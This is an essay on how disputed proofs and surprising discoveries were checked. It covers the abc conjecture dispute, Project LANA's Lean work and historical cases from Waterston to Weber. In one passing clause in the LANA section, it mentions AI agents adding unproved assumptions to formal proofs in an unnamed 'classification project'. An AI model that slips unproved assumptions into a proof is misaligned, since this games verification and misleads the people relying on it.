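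"∞-Groupoids and Homotopy Types", a 1991 paper by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky, claimed that algebraic structures with strict rules of composition could represent any space up to continuous deformation. In 1998 Carlos Simpson showed that they cannot represent even the ordinary sphere, because exchanging two pieces of surface on a sphere has an effect one dimension higher that the strict rules eliminate. The theorem was false, but Voevodsky believed it until the autumn of 2013.

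In a 2014 article on the origins of his later work, Voevodsky explained why Simpson's counterexample had not settled the matter. Simpson had not found the mistake in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof, so it was unclear whether his paper or theirs was wrong. They had already considered a similar objection and persuaded each other that it did not apply. They also had strong reputations by then. Other mathematicians quietly avoided the theorem, but no one challenged them in public.

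The other mistake was in Voevodsky's 1993 paper on motivic cohomology, the subject for which he won the medal. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it. In 1999 and 2000 Voevodsky lectured on it in Princeton while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step, and Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was false. He replaced it with a weaker, more complicated one. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it looks like arguments they know to be correct. The experience frightened him enough that he devoted much of the rest of his career to proof assistants.

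Like Katz, Deligne had to take responsibility for checking every line. The seminars had many more readers, but each reader could assume that somebody else had done the tedious part.

### Mochizuki's claim to have proved abc

The abc conjecture is about the equation a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d = 330, which is much larger than c. The product d is rarely smaller than c. One example is 3 + 125 = 128, which can be written as 3 + 5³ = 2⁷, so d is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30.

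O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states the conjecture exactly: for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c > d^(1+ε). The triple above is one of these exceptions for ε = 0.4, since 128 is about 30^1.43, and the conjecture allows only finitely many others. The ε is necessary because infinitely many triples have c > d. The equation 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ gives one for every n, since 8 divides 9ⁿ − 1, which keeps d below three quarters of c.

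Number theorists care about abc because so much follows from it. Suppose c is always less than d². If xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, then d is at most xyz, which is less than z³. So zⁿ would be less than z⁶, which is impossible when n is 6 or more, and Fermat's Last Theorem would follow for those n.

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) at Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling about 500 pages, that ended with a claimed proof of the abc conjecture. He called his method inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. The papers relied on long papers he had written earlier. Scientific American's *Proof Claimed for Deep Connection between Prime Numbers* quotes Dorian Goldfeld as saying that Mochizuki was probably the only person who knew all of it. Brian Conrad told the magazine that reading Mochizuki's work was worth the effort because of his earlier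 theorems and careful writing.

Three months after the papers appeared, Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had moved into data science, argued that anyone who claims a proof must convince others, who have no duty to try to understand it. Many tried anyway. In 2015, arithmetic geometers who were new to IUT presented Mochizuki's earlier papers to each other at a workshop in Oxford. Kiran Kedlaya of the University of California, San Diego, who took part, recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that the workshop was enlightening but brought no breakthrough.

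### The step to Corollary 3.12

Each triple a, b, c defines an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation. The curve's *height* is a number that measures how complicated it is, and a good enough bound on the height proves abc. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), Mochizuki explains his strategy with a simpler operation, raising numbers to a power N. This preserves multiplication but not addition, since (2 × 3)ᴺ = 2ᴺ × 3ᴺ but (2 + 3)ᴺ is not 2ᴺ + 3ᴺ.

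Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and glues them together by this operation, so that the copies share their multiplication but not their addition. A number with height h in one copy then corresponds to a number with height Nh in the other. He aims to describe both using only what the copies have in common, and to show that the two heights agree up to a small error E. That would give

Nh ≤ h + E, and therefore h ≤ E/(N − 1)

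so the height is bounded. This leaves out nearly all of the theory, but it shows where the result comes from. Everything depends on being allowed to compare the two heights on a single scale. In the papers the comparison takes place in the third one, in the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki, and left convinced that this step failed. An analogy is a circle of people who each measure lengths in their own units and tell the next person how to convert. A length converted all the way round the circle should come back unchanged. When Scholze and Stix wrote out a simplified version of the theory, a quantity that went round came back multiplied by a large factor. Correcting for the factor requires stretching one of the scales. In the terms used above, the inequality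 then becomes Nh ≤ Nh + E, which is true for any h and so gives no bound on it.

Mochizuki replied that the contradiction came from Scholze and Stix's simplification, which treated the copies as the same when his argument needs them to stay distinct. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), he complains that their manuscript contains no proof, or even a precise statement, of how the simplified theory relates to his own. He adds that no journal has published the manuscript and that they have refused his offers of further discussion.

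His reply is a fair response to one of their two objections. They had argued that the step could not work, and he can reasonably ask for a proof of that. But they had also reported that he had given them no convincing argument for the step. This objection doesn't depend on their simplification, and a referee can raise it without proving that the step cannot work.

James Douglas Boyd interviewed Mochizuki at length for his website, SciSci Research, and ended up sympathizing with the critics. In the comments on Woit (2025), *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, he compares using separate copies to running the two halves of a faulty line of code on different computers, so that no error message appears. Mochizuki wrote his 2025 report largely to denounce Boyd's article as irresponsible amateur journalism.

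### Publication and Joshi's alternative

Shinichi Mochizuki's papers on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) appeared in 2021 in *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, his institute's journal. He was its chief editor but took no part in handling the papers. Mochizuki now says that five papers on IUT have appeared in two refereed journals and that mathematicians have verified the theory countless times since 2012.

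Publication changed few minds outside Mochizuki's circle. Mathematicians usually accept the judgment of anonymous referees because they have no reason to doubt it, but Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had identified the step they doubted three years earlier. Readers who looked for an answer in the published version did not find one that satisfied them, and Scholze repeated in a 2021 review that the argument for Corollary 3.12 was not a proof.

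Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona disagrees with both sides. In a "final report" of May 2025, which a commenter quotes at length on Peter Woit's blog, Joshi argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete because it never properly establishes that the different copies exist. He says Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly inferred that such copies are impossible. He believes his own work fills this gap and completes the proof. Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University who has followed the dispute for years, notes that Mochizuki and Scholze both reject Joshi's argument and that the experts he asked were pessimistic. Woit hoped Joshi would submit it to a good journal with willing referees. He sees no point in non-experts discussing the proof until another expert can explain it.

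### Project LANA

On 31 March 2026, Fumiharu Kato of Japan's online ZEN University revealed that a group called LANA had been preparing to test IUT in Lean since the autumn of 2023. The name stands for "Lean for ANAbelian geometry", after the field from which IUT grew. The core members are Kato, Kedlaya, Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and Yuichiro Hoshi. Commelin and Topaz had led the Lean check of the proof that Scholze was unsure about. Commelin had always said that he would take on IUT only if experts in it joined. Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's at RIMS, agreed to explain the theory to the others.

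The group discussed the proof intensively for more than a year, in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. In the statements that ZEN Mathematics Center published, Topaz says that they kept arriving at the same point from different directions. They could now state this point precisely enough to write it in Lean, but could not get past it. Hoshi says with regret that many members still feel there is an insurmountable wall between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and that he has not yet fulfilled his role.

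Mochizuki published his own progress report on Lean the next month. He thinks the logic of IUT is so simple that verification is not the main reason to formalize it. He wants Lean code as a precise record that readers cannot misinterpret. As he describes it, people will not study the papers until they have seen a convincing summary, and they cannot understand a summary until they have studied the papers. His plan has five stages:

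1. the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12
2. the proof of Theorem 3.11, given the first two papers
3. the first two papers
4. the earlier work on which they depend, from 1995 to 2015
5. the numerical estimates

In April 2026 his group was early in the first stage. It had "skeletal" code, not yet fit for public release, for the last part of the step to Corollary 3.12. The code starts from an intermediate statement that he calls Theorem 3.11.5, which does not appear in the original papers. That statement may contain the disputed comparison as an unproved assumption, like those that AI agents added in the classification project. The code can't settle the dispute until others can read it and the group has also derived Theorem 3.11.5.

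LANA presented an interim report on 17 July 2026. According to ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the project suspends judgment on whether IUT proves abc, and many of its members find two things unclear. First, Mochizuki calculates the size of the q-pilot (roughly, the object whose size gives h) in two ways and treats the results as "tautologically equivalent", but the papers don't clearly explain why they are. Second, his algorithm has several possible outputs, and the papers don't clearly explain how one of them is identified with the data that the input determines. If either identification fails, nothing connects the two sides of the inequality.

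The members of LANA agree only in part with Scholze and Stix, according to the section of LANA's report that Wolfgang Keller quotes in a comment on Woit (2026), *Various and Sundry*. They accept that the conversions in the simplified version do not return to where they started, and that correcting this would leave an inequality too weak to prove abc. But as they understand Mochizuki, he compares two quantities within one copy, not across the two copies, so the objection does not by itself defeat his strategy. The strategy depends on a compatibility condition, numbered (9-1) in their report, which is "not manifestly false" but which they cannot prove.

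Woit sees this as a defeat for Mochizuki. He argues that LANA found a gap where Scholze and Stix had found one, so the journal published a proof with a gap and its refereeing failed. He thinks it implausible that a complete proof exists and everyone else has failed to understand it, though he calls this a non-expert opinion. Kedlaya had said in March that the apparent inconsistency of IUT came from a miscommunication and that its status was unresolved.

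These views can be reconciled. LANA's work weakens Scholze's 2020 claim that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work", but it greatly strengthens the claim that the papers do not contain a proof of Corollary 3.12. The group had a sympathetic leader and experts in the right field, and it studied for more than a year with a colleague of Mochizuki as a teacher. If its members cannot derive the step, the papers do not prove it by the standard that mathematicians apply to everyone else, even if Mochizuki knows how to prove it.

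### Why the abc dispute stalled

Ramanujan, de Branges and Perelman all gave their readers something to test early on. A false formula would have failed a numerical check, and specialists could use Perelman's first theorems whether or not he had proved the Poincaré conjecture. IUT's main result is an inequality that most number theorists already expected to be true. Testing examples can't show whether the proof is right, because they would come out the same either way. Boyd hopes that specialists will extract useful geometry from the papers, but that would not show that the proof of abc works.

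Like Perelman, Mochizuki has answered questions about his proof. He spent a week discussing it with Scholze and Stix, and has written hundreds of pages of explanation since. But after a few weeks with Perelman, other people could reconstruct his argument without him, and three pairs of authors did. Most of the people who say they understand the disputed step in IUT have worked closely with Mochizuki. LANA was a serious attempt to extend that understanding to a mixed group. Hoshi's teaching helped its members understand much more of the theory, but they still could not derive the step.

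Narrowing a dispute to one step helps only if the author accepts that he owes an argument for it. Wiles accepted this. In a comment on Woit's 2025 post, DL describes pointing out eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers over a decade, and those authors accepted it too. Typically the author thought for a couple of days that DL had misunderstood, then agreed there was a gap and spent some months trying to repair it before withdrawing the claim. Mochizuki has maintained since 2018 that there is no gap. His opponents think further discussion is useless, so neither side expects to learn anything from the other.

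Formalization in Lean is not guaranteed to end this dispute. Timothy Chow, a mathematician who also commented on that post, points out that a successful formalization would settle the main controversy, but a failed one would prove little because Mochizuki could blame the people who attempted it. The only formal result that would refute him is a disproof of abc itself, which hardly anyone expects. In 2025 Chow also saw no sign that anybody on Mochizuki's side thought formalization worth doing. He could not have known about LANA, and within weeks Mochizuki was calling formalization an important goal, so both sides now at least accept the same test.

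A proof of the abc conjecture by another route would not settle whether Mochizuki's proof is correct, because somebody would still have to show that his Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. Similarly, Baker and Stark each solved the class number one problem after Heegner, but Heegner's own proof was vindicated only when Stark reread his paper and filled the gap.

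## Case histories of discoveries rejected or ignored at first

Harold Stark could show that Heegner was right by rereading his paper. Rereading is seldom enough to confirm a claim about nature, because a paper's reasoning can be sound even if the sample was contaminated. Reviewers therefore weigh a surprising result against what they already believe about the subject, and those beliefs are sometimes wrong.

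### Why scientists resist discoveries

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published an article in *Science* on scientists' resistance to discoveries. Earlier writers had mostly blamed religion and ideology, and Barber added sources within science. Scientists may resist a discovery because it conflicts with the theories they already hold, their ideas about method (such as a distrust of mathematics) or their religious convictions. They may also discount a claim for social reasons, because its author has low standing, comes from another specialty, belongs to a rival school or is much younger than they are. Barber retold a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name had come off a paper he sent to the British Association. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

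The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent proposed a different explanation in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972). He called a discovery premature if nobody can connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. Scientists may notice such a discovery and even think it important, but they cannot do much with it.

Hiding authors' names from referees might help when they reject a discovery out of prejudice against an unknown author, but it does not help when they reject it because it does not fit with anything they know.

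### Waterston's theory of gases

John James Waterston, a Scottish engineer who taught naval cadets in Bombay, sent the Royal Society of London a paper on gases in December 1845. He proposed that a gas consists of molecules flying about freely, and that its pressure comes from their collisions with the walls. A simplified version of the argument starts with a cubic box of side L that contains N molecules of mass m, all moving at speed v. A molecule that travels straight back and forth between two walls hits each of them once every 2L/v seconds and delivers a momentum of 2mv each time, so the average force on a wall is mv²/L. If a third of the molecules move in each of the three directions, the pressure is

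p = Nmv²/(3L³)

Nm/L³ is the density of the gas, so the pressure is proportional to the density and to the square of the speed.

Waterston also concluded that in a mixture of gases the mean square speed of the molecules is inversely proportional to their weight, so molecules 16 times as heavy as others should move a quarter as fast. This agrees with the chemist Thomas Graham's experimental law, published in 1833, that gases diffuse at rates inversely proportional to the square roots of their densities.

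Both referees advised against publishing Waterston's paper. Baden Powell, professor of geometry at Oxford, thought molecular impacts "by no means a satisfactory basis for a mathematical theory." The astronomer John William Lubbock called the paper "nothing but nonsense, unfit even for reading before the Society." Brush, in *Waterston, John James*, considers these verdicts harsh, because many scientists already accepted the relation between heat and mechanical energy on which the theory rested. Doubt about the premise was reasonable, since nobody had direct evidence of free molecules. But the objections Brush quotes concern only the premise, and a referee could have compared the premise's consequences with Graham's measurements.

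The Society's rules made the rejection much worse. A paper by an outsider became the Society's property once a fellow presented it, whether or not the Society printed it. Waterston had kept no copy, so he could not publish it elsewhere. The Society printed only a brief abstract, which gave "no adequate idea of the scope of the memoir," according to a later comment quoted in the archive's entry for *Referee's report by John William Lubbock* (1846). Waterston circulated a longer summary at his own expense, but it received little response.

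August Krönig revived the kinetic theory of gases in 1856, and Rudolf Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell soon developed it much further. The theory predicted that a gas of single atoms needs 5/3 as much heat to warm it at constant pressure as at constant volume, and in 1876 August Kundt and Emil Warburg confirmed that ratio in mercury vapor. Waterston had calculated the ratio as 4/3 because of a numerical error.

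Rayleigh, then secretary of the Royal Society, found the manuscript in the archive in 1891, eight years after Waterston's death, by following a reference in one of Waterston's later papers. He had it printed the next year and judged that publishing it in the 1840s would have advanced the subject by ten or fifteen years. But he did not blame the Society much, and he advised unknown authors with great ambitions to begin with limited work "whose value is easily judged."

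### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brno, crossed peas with round seeds and peas with wrinkled seeds. All the hybrid seeds were round. When he grew them and let the plants fertilize themselves, he got 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. He supposed that a hybrid is equally likely to pass on a factor for roundness, R, or a factor for wrinkling, r. The four equally likely combinations are RR, Rr, rR and rr, and only the last produces a wrinkled seed.

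*Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth* (2022) recounts that Mendel published his results in 1866 and sent the paper to botanists across Europe. The journal was less obscure than legend suggests. According to Gliboff (2015), in *The Mendelian and Non-Mendelian Origins of Genetics*, it had more than 300 subscribers, and major libraries held copies. Other botanists cited Mendel's paper in 1869 and 1881.

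Gliboff argues that readers had little reason to see a breakthrough in Mendel's pea results because they knew of too many exceptions. Max Wichura had described willow hybrids that bred true instead of splitting into the parental types. Mendel himself had crossed white-flowered and purple-red beans and got a range of colors. Carl von Nägeli, an eminent botanist in Munich, regarded the pea results with what Mendel called "mistrustful caution" but encouraged his experiments on hawkweeds. The hawkweed hybrids also bred true. Botanists discovered decades later that hawkweeds form most of their seeds without fertilization, which made them an unlucky choice for Mendel's second plant.

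Glass (1974), in *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity*, also thinks that botanists doubted how general Mendel's result was. They wanted to know how species arise, and crosses between varieties of garden pea seemed to have little bearing on that. He compares Mendel with Archibald Garrod, who in the 1900s explained several inherited disorders as blocked steps in the body's chemistry, each due to a missing enzyme. Garrod was a distinguished physician and published prominently, yet geneticists made little use of his work for about 36 years. Low standing therefore cannot fully explain neglect.

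The neglect of Mendel's work ended in 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported the same pattern from their own crosses in several species. *Johann Gregor Mendel* (2016) describes these reports as independent replications, though historians question how much de Vries already knew of Mendel's paper. By then microscopists had also watched chromosomes separate during the formation of sex cells, so Mendel's factors had a plausible place in the cell. The exceptions remained, and the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon used them to attack Mendel's laws in 1902, while Mendel's supporters treated them as problems to solve.

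Botanists in the 1860s were right to doubt that Mendel's ratios held for all plants, but they had much less excuse for not checking them in peas, which would have taken a garden and a few summers.

### Avery, MacLeod and McCarty on DNA

In 1928 Fred Griffith discovered that harmless pneumonia bacteria, when mixed with dead bacteria of a virulent type, could turn into that type and pass the change on to their descendants. Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty of the Rockefeller Institute spent years purifying the substance responsible, and in 1944 they reported that it was almost certainly DNA. Further tests supported their conclusion, because an enzyme that breaks down DNA destroyed the effect and enzymes that break down proteins did not.

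Most biologists expected genes to consist of protein because they thought DNA was too monotonous. The prevailing theory was that its four chemical units repeated in a fixed order. A chain of 1,000 units can have 4¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences if the order is free, but under this theory every such chain was the same. Alfred Mirsky, a colleague of Avery's, also suspected that a trace of protein remained in the samples. Glass heard geneticists raise the same worry at a 1946 meeting in Cold Spring Harbor. They reasoned that the change required only a single gene, so a trace of protein might be enough to carry it.

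Avery's discovery was Stent's main example of prematurity. Leading geneticists wrote 26 essays for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics in 1950, and only Mirsky's discussed its implications. Stent admitted he had failed to appreciate the discovery himself when he entered the field in 1948.

Several people who had been there disagreed with Stent. Glass remembered that geneticists at the 1946 meeting discussed the work widely and with great interest. By 1951 researchers had transferred a second trait, resistance to penicillin, and had found similar transformations in other bacteria. Glass considers eight years rapid progress for a young field recovering from the war. The Scientist's *'Unlimited in its Implications...'* reports that Joshua Lederberg, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work in genetics, wrote in his diary in 1945 of "the excruciating pleasure of reading Avery." Lederberg sent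 *Scientific American* a rebuttal, *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity'*, which the magazine did not publish. In another reply, he suggested that the neglect of Griffith's discovery needed more explanation than the neglect of Avery's.

Stent's critics are right that Avery was not ignored, but Stent claimed only that geneticists could not build on Avery's result. The experiments Glass lists count against that claim, though they do not show that most geneticists were convinced. In *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene*, Stegenga (2011) describes the reception as mixed, which fits both sets of evidence.

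Erwin Chargaff removed the first objection by 1950, when he showed that the proportions of the four units of DNA differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase reported that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 percent of the viral DNA goes in and at least 80 percent of the protein stays outside. Opinion changed within months. Yet their experiment ruled out protein less thoroughly than earlier work had. Up to a fifth of the viral protein might have entered the bacterium, whereas Rollin Hotchkiss had already reduced the possible protein in Avery's kind of sample to about 0.02 percent. The 1952 experiment persuaded people because it used a different organism and method, and because Chargaff had given them a reason to think that DNA could carry information.

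### McClintock's moving genes

In the 1940s Barbara McClintock found that some pieces of maize chromosomes can move from one place to another, a process called transposition. She won a Nobel Prize for this discovery in 1983. According to the usual story, nobody believed her until molecular biologists rediscovered transposition in the 1970s. *The struggle for life of the genome's selfish architects* (2011) repeats this story, describing years of "incredulity, rejection and sarcasm."

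The historian Nathaniel Comfort examined McClintock's notebooks and her colleagues' papers. In *The real point is control*, he reports that maize geneticists accepted transposition at once, confirmed it repeatedly in the early 1950s and considered it a classic discovery by the end of the decade. They doubted her much more speculative theory that these moving genetic elements control how an organism develops. *Controlling systems and controlling legacies* (2024) relates that people who heard her speak at Cold Spring Harbor in 1951 remembered that this theory was the part they could not follow. Carla Keirns, who reviewed Comfort's biography of McClintock for *American Scientist* (2002), notes that biologists have never accepted the theory.

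Comfort's account is more convincing because it rests largely on records from the time, while the usual story depends heavily on what McClintock said later. Her colleagues accepted what they could confirm and doubted the rest, which is how reviewers ought to treat a claim they can only partly confirm. But most of them regarded the genes' movements as random and meaningless, and saw their wider importance only after others had found moving genes in bacteria.

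### Wegener's drifting continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum the Atlantic, occur on both sides of it. Ancient glaciers left marks in India and other places that are now warm.

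Most geologists explained matching fossils on separate continents by supposing that land bridges had once joined the continents and then sunk. Alfred Wegener pointed out that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on the denser material below, so a land bridge should not sink. He proposed instead that the continents had moved, and suggested that the tides and the Earth's rotation moved them, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener's direct evidence of movement was also wrong. He relied on longitude measurements that indicated Greenland was moving away from Europe by more than ten meters a year, when the true figure is a few centimeters at most.

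Arthur Holmes suggested a better mechanism for continental drift in the late 1920s, slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust. Nobody could observe such currents, and few geologists changed their minds.

The evidence that persuaded geologists that continents move came from the sea floor. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field occasionally reverses. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves away on both sides. If so, stripes of normal and reversed magnetism should be symmetrical about the ridge. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper. In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published a survey of a Pacific ridge whose stripes were almost perfectly symmetrical. They inferred that the sea floor moved about 4.5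 centimeters a year on each side. Within a few years most geologists accepted continental drift, more than half a century after Wegener proposed it.

Jeffreys was right that the forces Wegener proposed were too weak to move continents, and nobody should have accepted the figures Wegener cited for Greenland's drift. But geologists were wrong to dismiss the fossil and glacial evidence for continental drift because it lacked a mechanism, even though they had accepted the ice ages long before they agreed on a cause.

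### Shechtman's quasicrystals

On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist visiting the US National Bureau of Standards, fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminum and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots that looked the same when rotated by a tenth of a turn. Sharp spots indicated that the atoms were arranged in an orderly way. Crystallographers believed that any orderly arrangement had to repeat at regular intervals, but no repeating pattern can have this symmetry.

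The proof is short. Let A and B be two equivalent points of the pattern, separated by d, the shortest distance between any two such points. Rotating B about A by an angle θ, and A about B by the same angle in the opposite direction, gives two new points. If the pattern has this symmetry, they also belong to it. The distance between them is d(1 − 2 cos θ), ignoring the sign. This is 0.38d for a fifth of a turn (θ = 72°) and 0.62d for a tenth. Both are impossible, because no two equivalent points are closer than d.

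Crystallographers could readily explain a forbidden pattern as the product of twins, which are several ordinary crystals that have grown together at different angles. Shechtman looked for twins and found none, but the head of his group gave him a textbook to read and later asked him to leave. The *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected his first paper in 1984. *Physical Review Letters* published a second, written with three coauthors, that November. A few weeks later Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt described how atoms could form an orderly pattern that never repeats, rather like the tilings Roger Penrose had invented in the 1970s. They called such materials quasicrystals.

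The proof was correct, but crystallographers had wrongly assumed that all ordered structures repeat. Other laboratories soon reproduced Shechtman's pattern. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, still insisted that it came from twinned crystals. Some crystallographers wanted evidence from X-rays, their most trusted method, which required larger specimens than Shechtman had. By 1987 researchers had grown large enough specimens, and the X-ray results convinced most of the doubters. Pauling never accepted quasicrystals. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in 2011.

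Shechtman's colleagues reasonably suspected twinned crystals, which were a common cause of such patterns and which they could test for. But sending him back to a textbook was misguided, since he knew the rule and was reporting evidence against it.

### What ended the delays

New evidence usually did more to change scientists' minds than a second look at the original paper. It persuaded them most readily when it came from a different method, as with the viruses, the magnetic stripes and the X-rays. Repeating an experiment with the same method may repeat the same mistake. If twinned crystals had caused Shechtman's pattern, other laboratories could have made the same alloy, seen the same spots and drawn the same wrong conclusion.

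A mechanism connecting the claim to accepted knowledge also helped, but was not always necessary. Holmes's proposed convection currents made little difference without measurements, and geologists accepted the measurements of the 1960s while still arguing about what drives the plates. The connection mattered more for Avery because his chemistry was already good and the main obstacle was the belief that DNA was too simple to carry heredity.

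### Polanyi's defense of rejection

Between 1914 and 1916 Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who later became a philosopher, published a theory of how gases collect on solid surfaces. He assumed that the surface attracts each gas molecule with a force that depends only on the molecule's position, not on other molecules nearby. He had strong experimental evidence, but scientists had just discovered how important electrical forces are in matter, and an electrical attraction would not behave this way. They thought the theory so ridiculous that Polanyi believed he would have lost his career if he had not also published more acceptable work. In the 1930s physicists used quantum mechanics to explain a kind of attraction that does behave as he had assumed, but according to Stent, nobody rediscovered the theory until the 1950s.

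Polanyi nevertheless thought his critics had acted properly. Stent quotes him as saying that this "miscarriage of the scientific method" was unavoidable. Scientists need a shared view of nature to guide their research, he argued, so they must presume that evidence against it is invalid and disregard it even when they cannot explain it, in the hope that it will turn out to be false or irrelevant. In *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a collection of responses to Stent, Hook attributes a similar argument to Stent himself, that a community that took every such claim seriously would be overwhelmed by false leads.

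A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a field receives 1,000 surprising claims a year, of which ten are true, and each takes a specialist a month to test. Testing them all would take about 83 years of work, and more than 82 of those years would go to false claims.

But some claims are easier to test than others. Mendel's work on peas was easy to repeat, while nobody in the 1920s could have surveyed the magnetism of the sea floor. The argument also justifies only ignoring a claim. It doesn't justify keeping an author's only manuscript or threatening a career, neither of which saves reviewers much work. And if everyone followed Polanyi's rule strictly, no evidence could overturn an accepted view. The rule did no lasting damage in his own case because physicists working on a different problem happened to discover the missing force.

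### Prematurity without hindsight

Critics of Stent object that we can recognize a premature discovery only after it has turned out to be right. Even the question that prompted the essays in Hook's volume (2002), why scientists reject some discoveries that are "later seen to be valid," depends on hindsight.

Stent had anticipated this objection and gave an example from his own day. In the 1960s some psychologists reported that they had trained animals, injected extracts of their tissue into untrained ones, and transferred the memory of the task. Hardly any neurophysiologists tried to check this, although it would have been very important if true. Stent called the claim premature "whether true or false," because no one could explain, from what was then known about the brain, how molecules could store memories in this way.

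His test works without hindsight, but it picks out false claims as well as true ones. It can therefore explain why reviewers ignore a claim, but they cannot use it to find out whether they are making a mistake. Other laboratories could not reliably repeat the memory experiments, and researchers abandoned them during the 1970s. The neurophysiologists who had ignored the experiments missed nothing, though they had judged the claim in much the same way as the chemists who dismissed Polanyi.

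## Case histories of measurements that others could not repeat

A failed replication is hardest to interpret when the experiment requires a trained observer or an instrument few people can build, because outsiders have little way to tell whether the error was in the original claim or the repeat.

### Blondlot's N-rays

In early 1903, René Blondlot, a well-known physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. X-rays had been discovered only seven years earlier, and physicists had found several other kinds of radiation since, so another was not surprising. N-rays supposedly came from many ordinary objects and made a small spark or a spot of luminous paint look slightly brighter. Observers judged the change in brightness by eye, in a dark room. Hines (1996), in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, counts at least 30 papers that confirmed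 the rays in less than a year.

Many skilled physicists saw nothing, including Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Berlin. Robert Wood of Johns Hopkins University visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904 and saw nothing either. His hosts said his eyes were not sensitive enough. In a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints, Wood described testing theirs by asking them to say when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They reported changes while his hand was still, and when it moved, the changes they reported did not match its movements.

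Another experiment used an aluminum prism, which was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. The experimenter moved a thin luminous line across the spectrum and noted where it brightened. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the experimenter kept finding the bright places in the same positions. Wood also asked which way the prism was facing. The experimenter and his assistant were wrong all three times, and blamed fatigue.

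Three wrong answers to a question with two possible answers prove little, because someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight. Removing the prism was a much better test. There could be no spectrum without it, so the experimenter must have been seeing what he expected to see.

Wood proposed a longer test with photographs. Water was supposed to block the rays, so one person would put a wet or dry screen in front of them, and a second person would expose the plates without knowing which screen was there. Someone guessing the screens for a dozen plates would get them all right about once in 4,096 attempts. In 1906 Blondlot refused a similar test proposed by a French journal, saying the phenomena were too delicate. By then hardly anyone else was reporting N-rays. Hines cites the historian Mary Jo Nye, who found that the French Academy of Sciences received only one more confirmation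 in the years after Wood's letter.

### Weber's gravitational waves

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze everything they pass through. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect them with aluminum cylinders that a passing wave would make vibrate. Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660-Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969) describes cylinders 153 centimeters long and 66 across, each hanging from a wire in a vacuum. Crystals on the surface turned vibrations into a voltage and could register movements of 10⁻¹⁶ meters, less than a tenth of the width of a proton.

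Heat keeps the atoms in a detector's cylinder moving, and this motion alone often makes the signal jump. Weber therefore used two detectors, one in Maryland and one about 1,000 kilometers away near Chicago. He counted a coincidence when both signals rose above a threshold within 0.44 seconds of each other. If each detector crosses its threshold 100 times a day at random, about one coincidence will occur by chance every ten days. Weber estimated the number of chance coincidences by delaying one signal, which removes real coincidences but leaves chance ones as common as before. Bartusiak (2000) reports in *Bars and Measures* that the count fell when Weber did this.

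At a conference in Cincinnati in June 1969, Weber announced 17 coincidences in 81 days, and the audience applauded. Within a year at least ten other groups were building or proposing detectors. According to APS's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*, he reported 311 more coincidences in 1970, apparently from the center of the Milky Way. Levine and Garwin (1975), in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*, pointed out that to produce so many, sources in our galaxy would have had to use up much of its mass within 100 million years, though the galaxy is about 100 times older.

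Physics Today's *No gravity-wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported that new detectors had found no signals in 18 days at IBM and none in three months at Bell Labs. Weber replied that the IBM cylinder was too small. IBM's larger cylinder weighed 480 kilograms, compared with about 1,500 for his own.

### The faults in Weber's analysis

Other physicists meanwhile examined how Weber processed his data. Richard Garwin of IBM described their findings in *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, a letter in the December 1974 issue of Physics Today.

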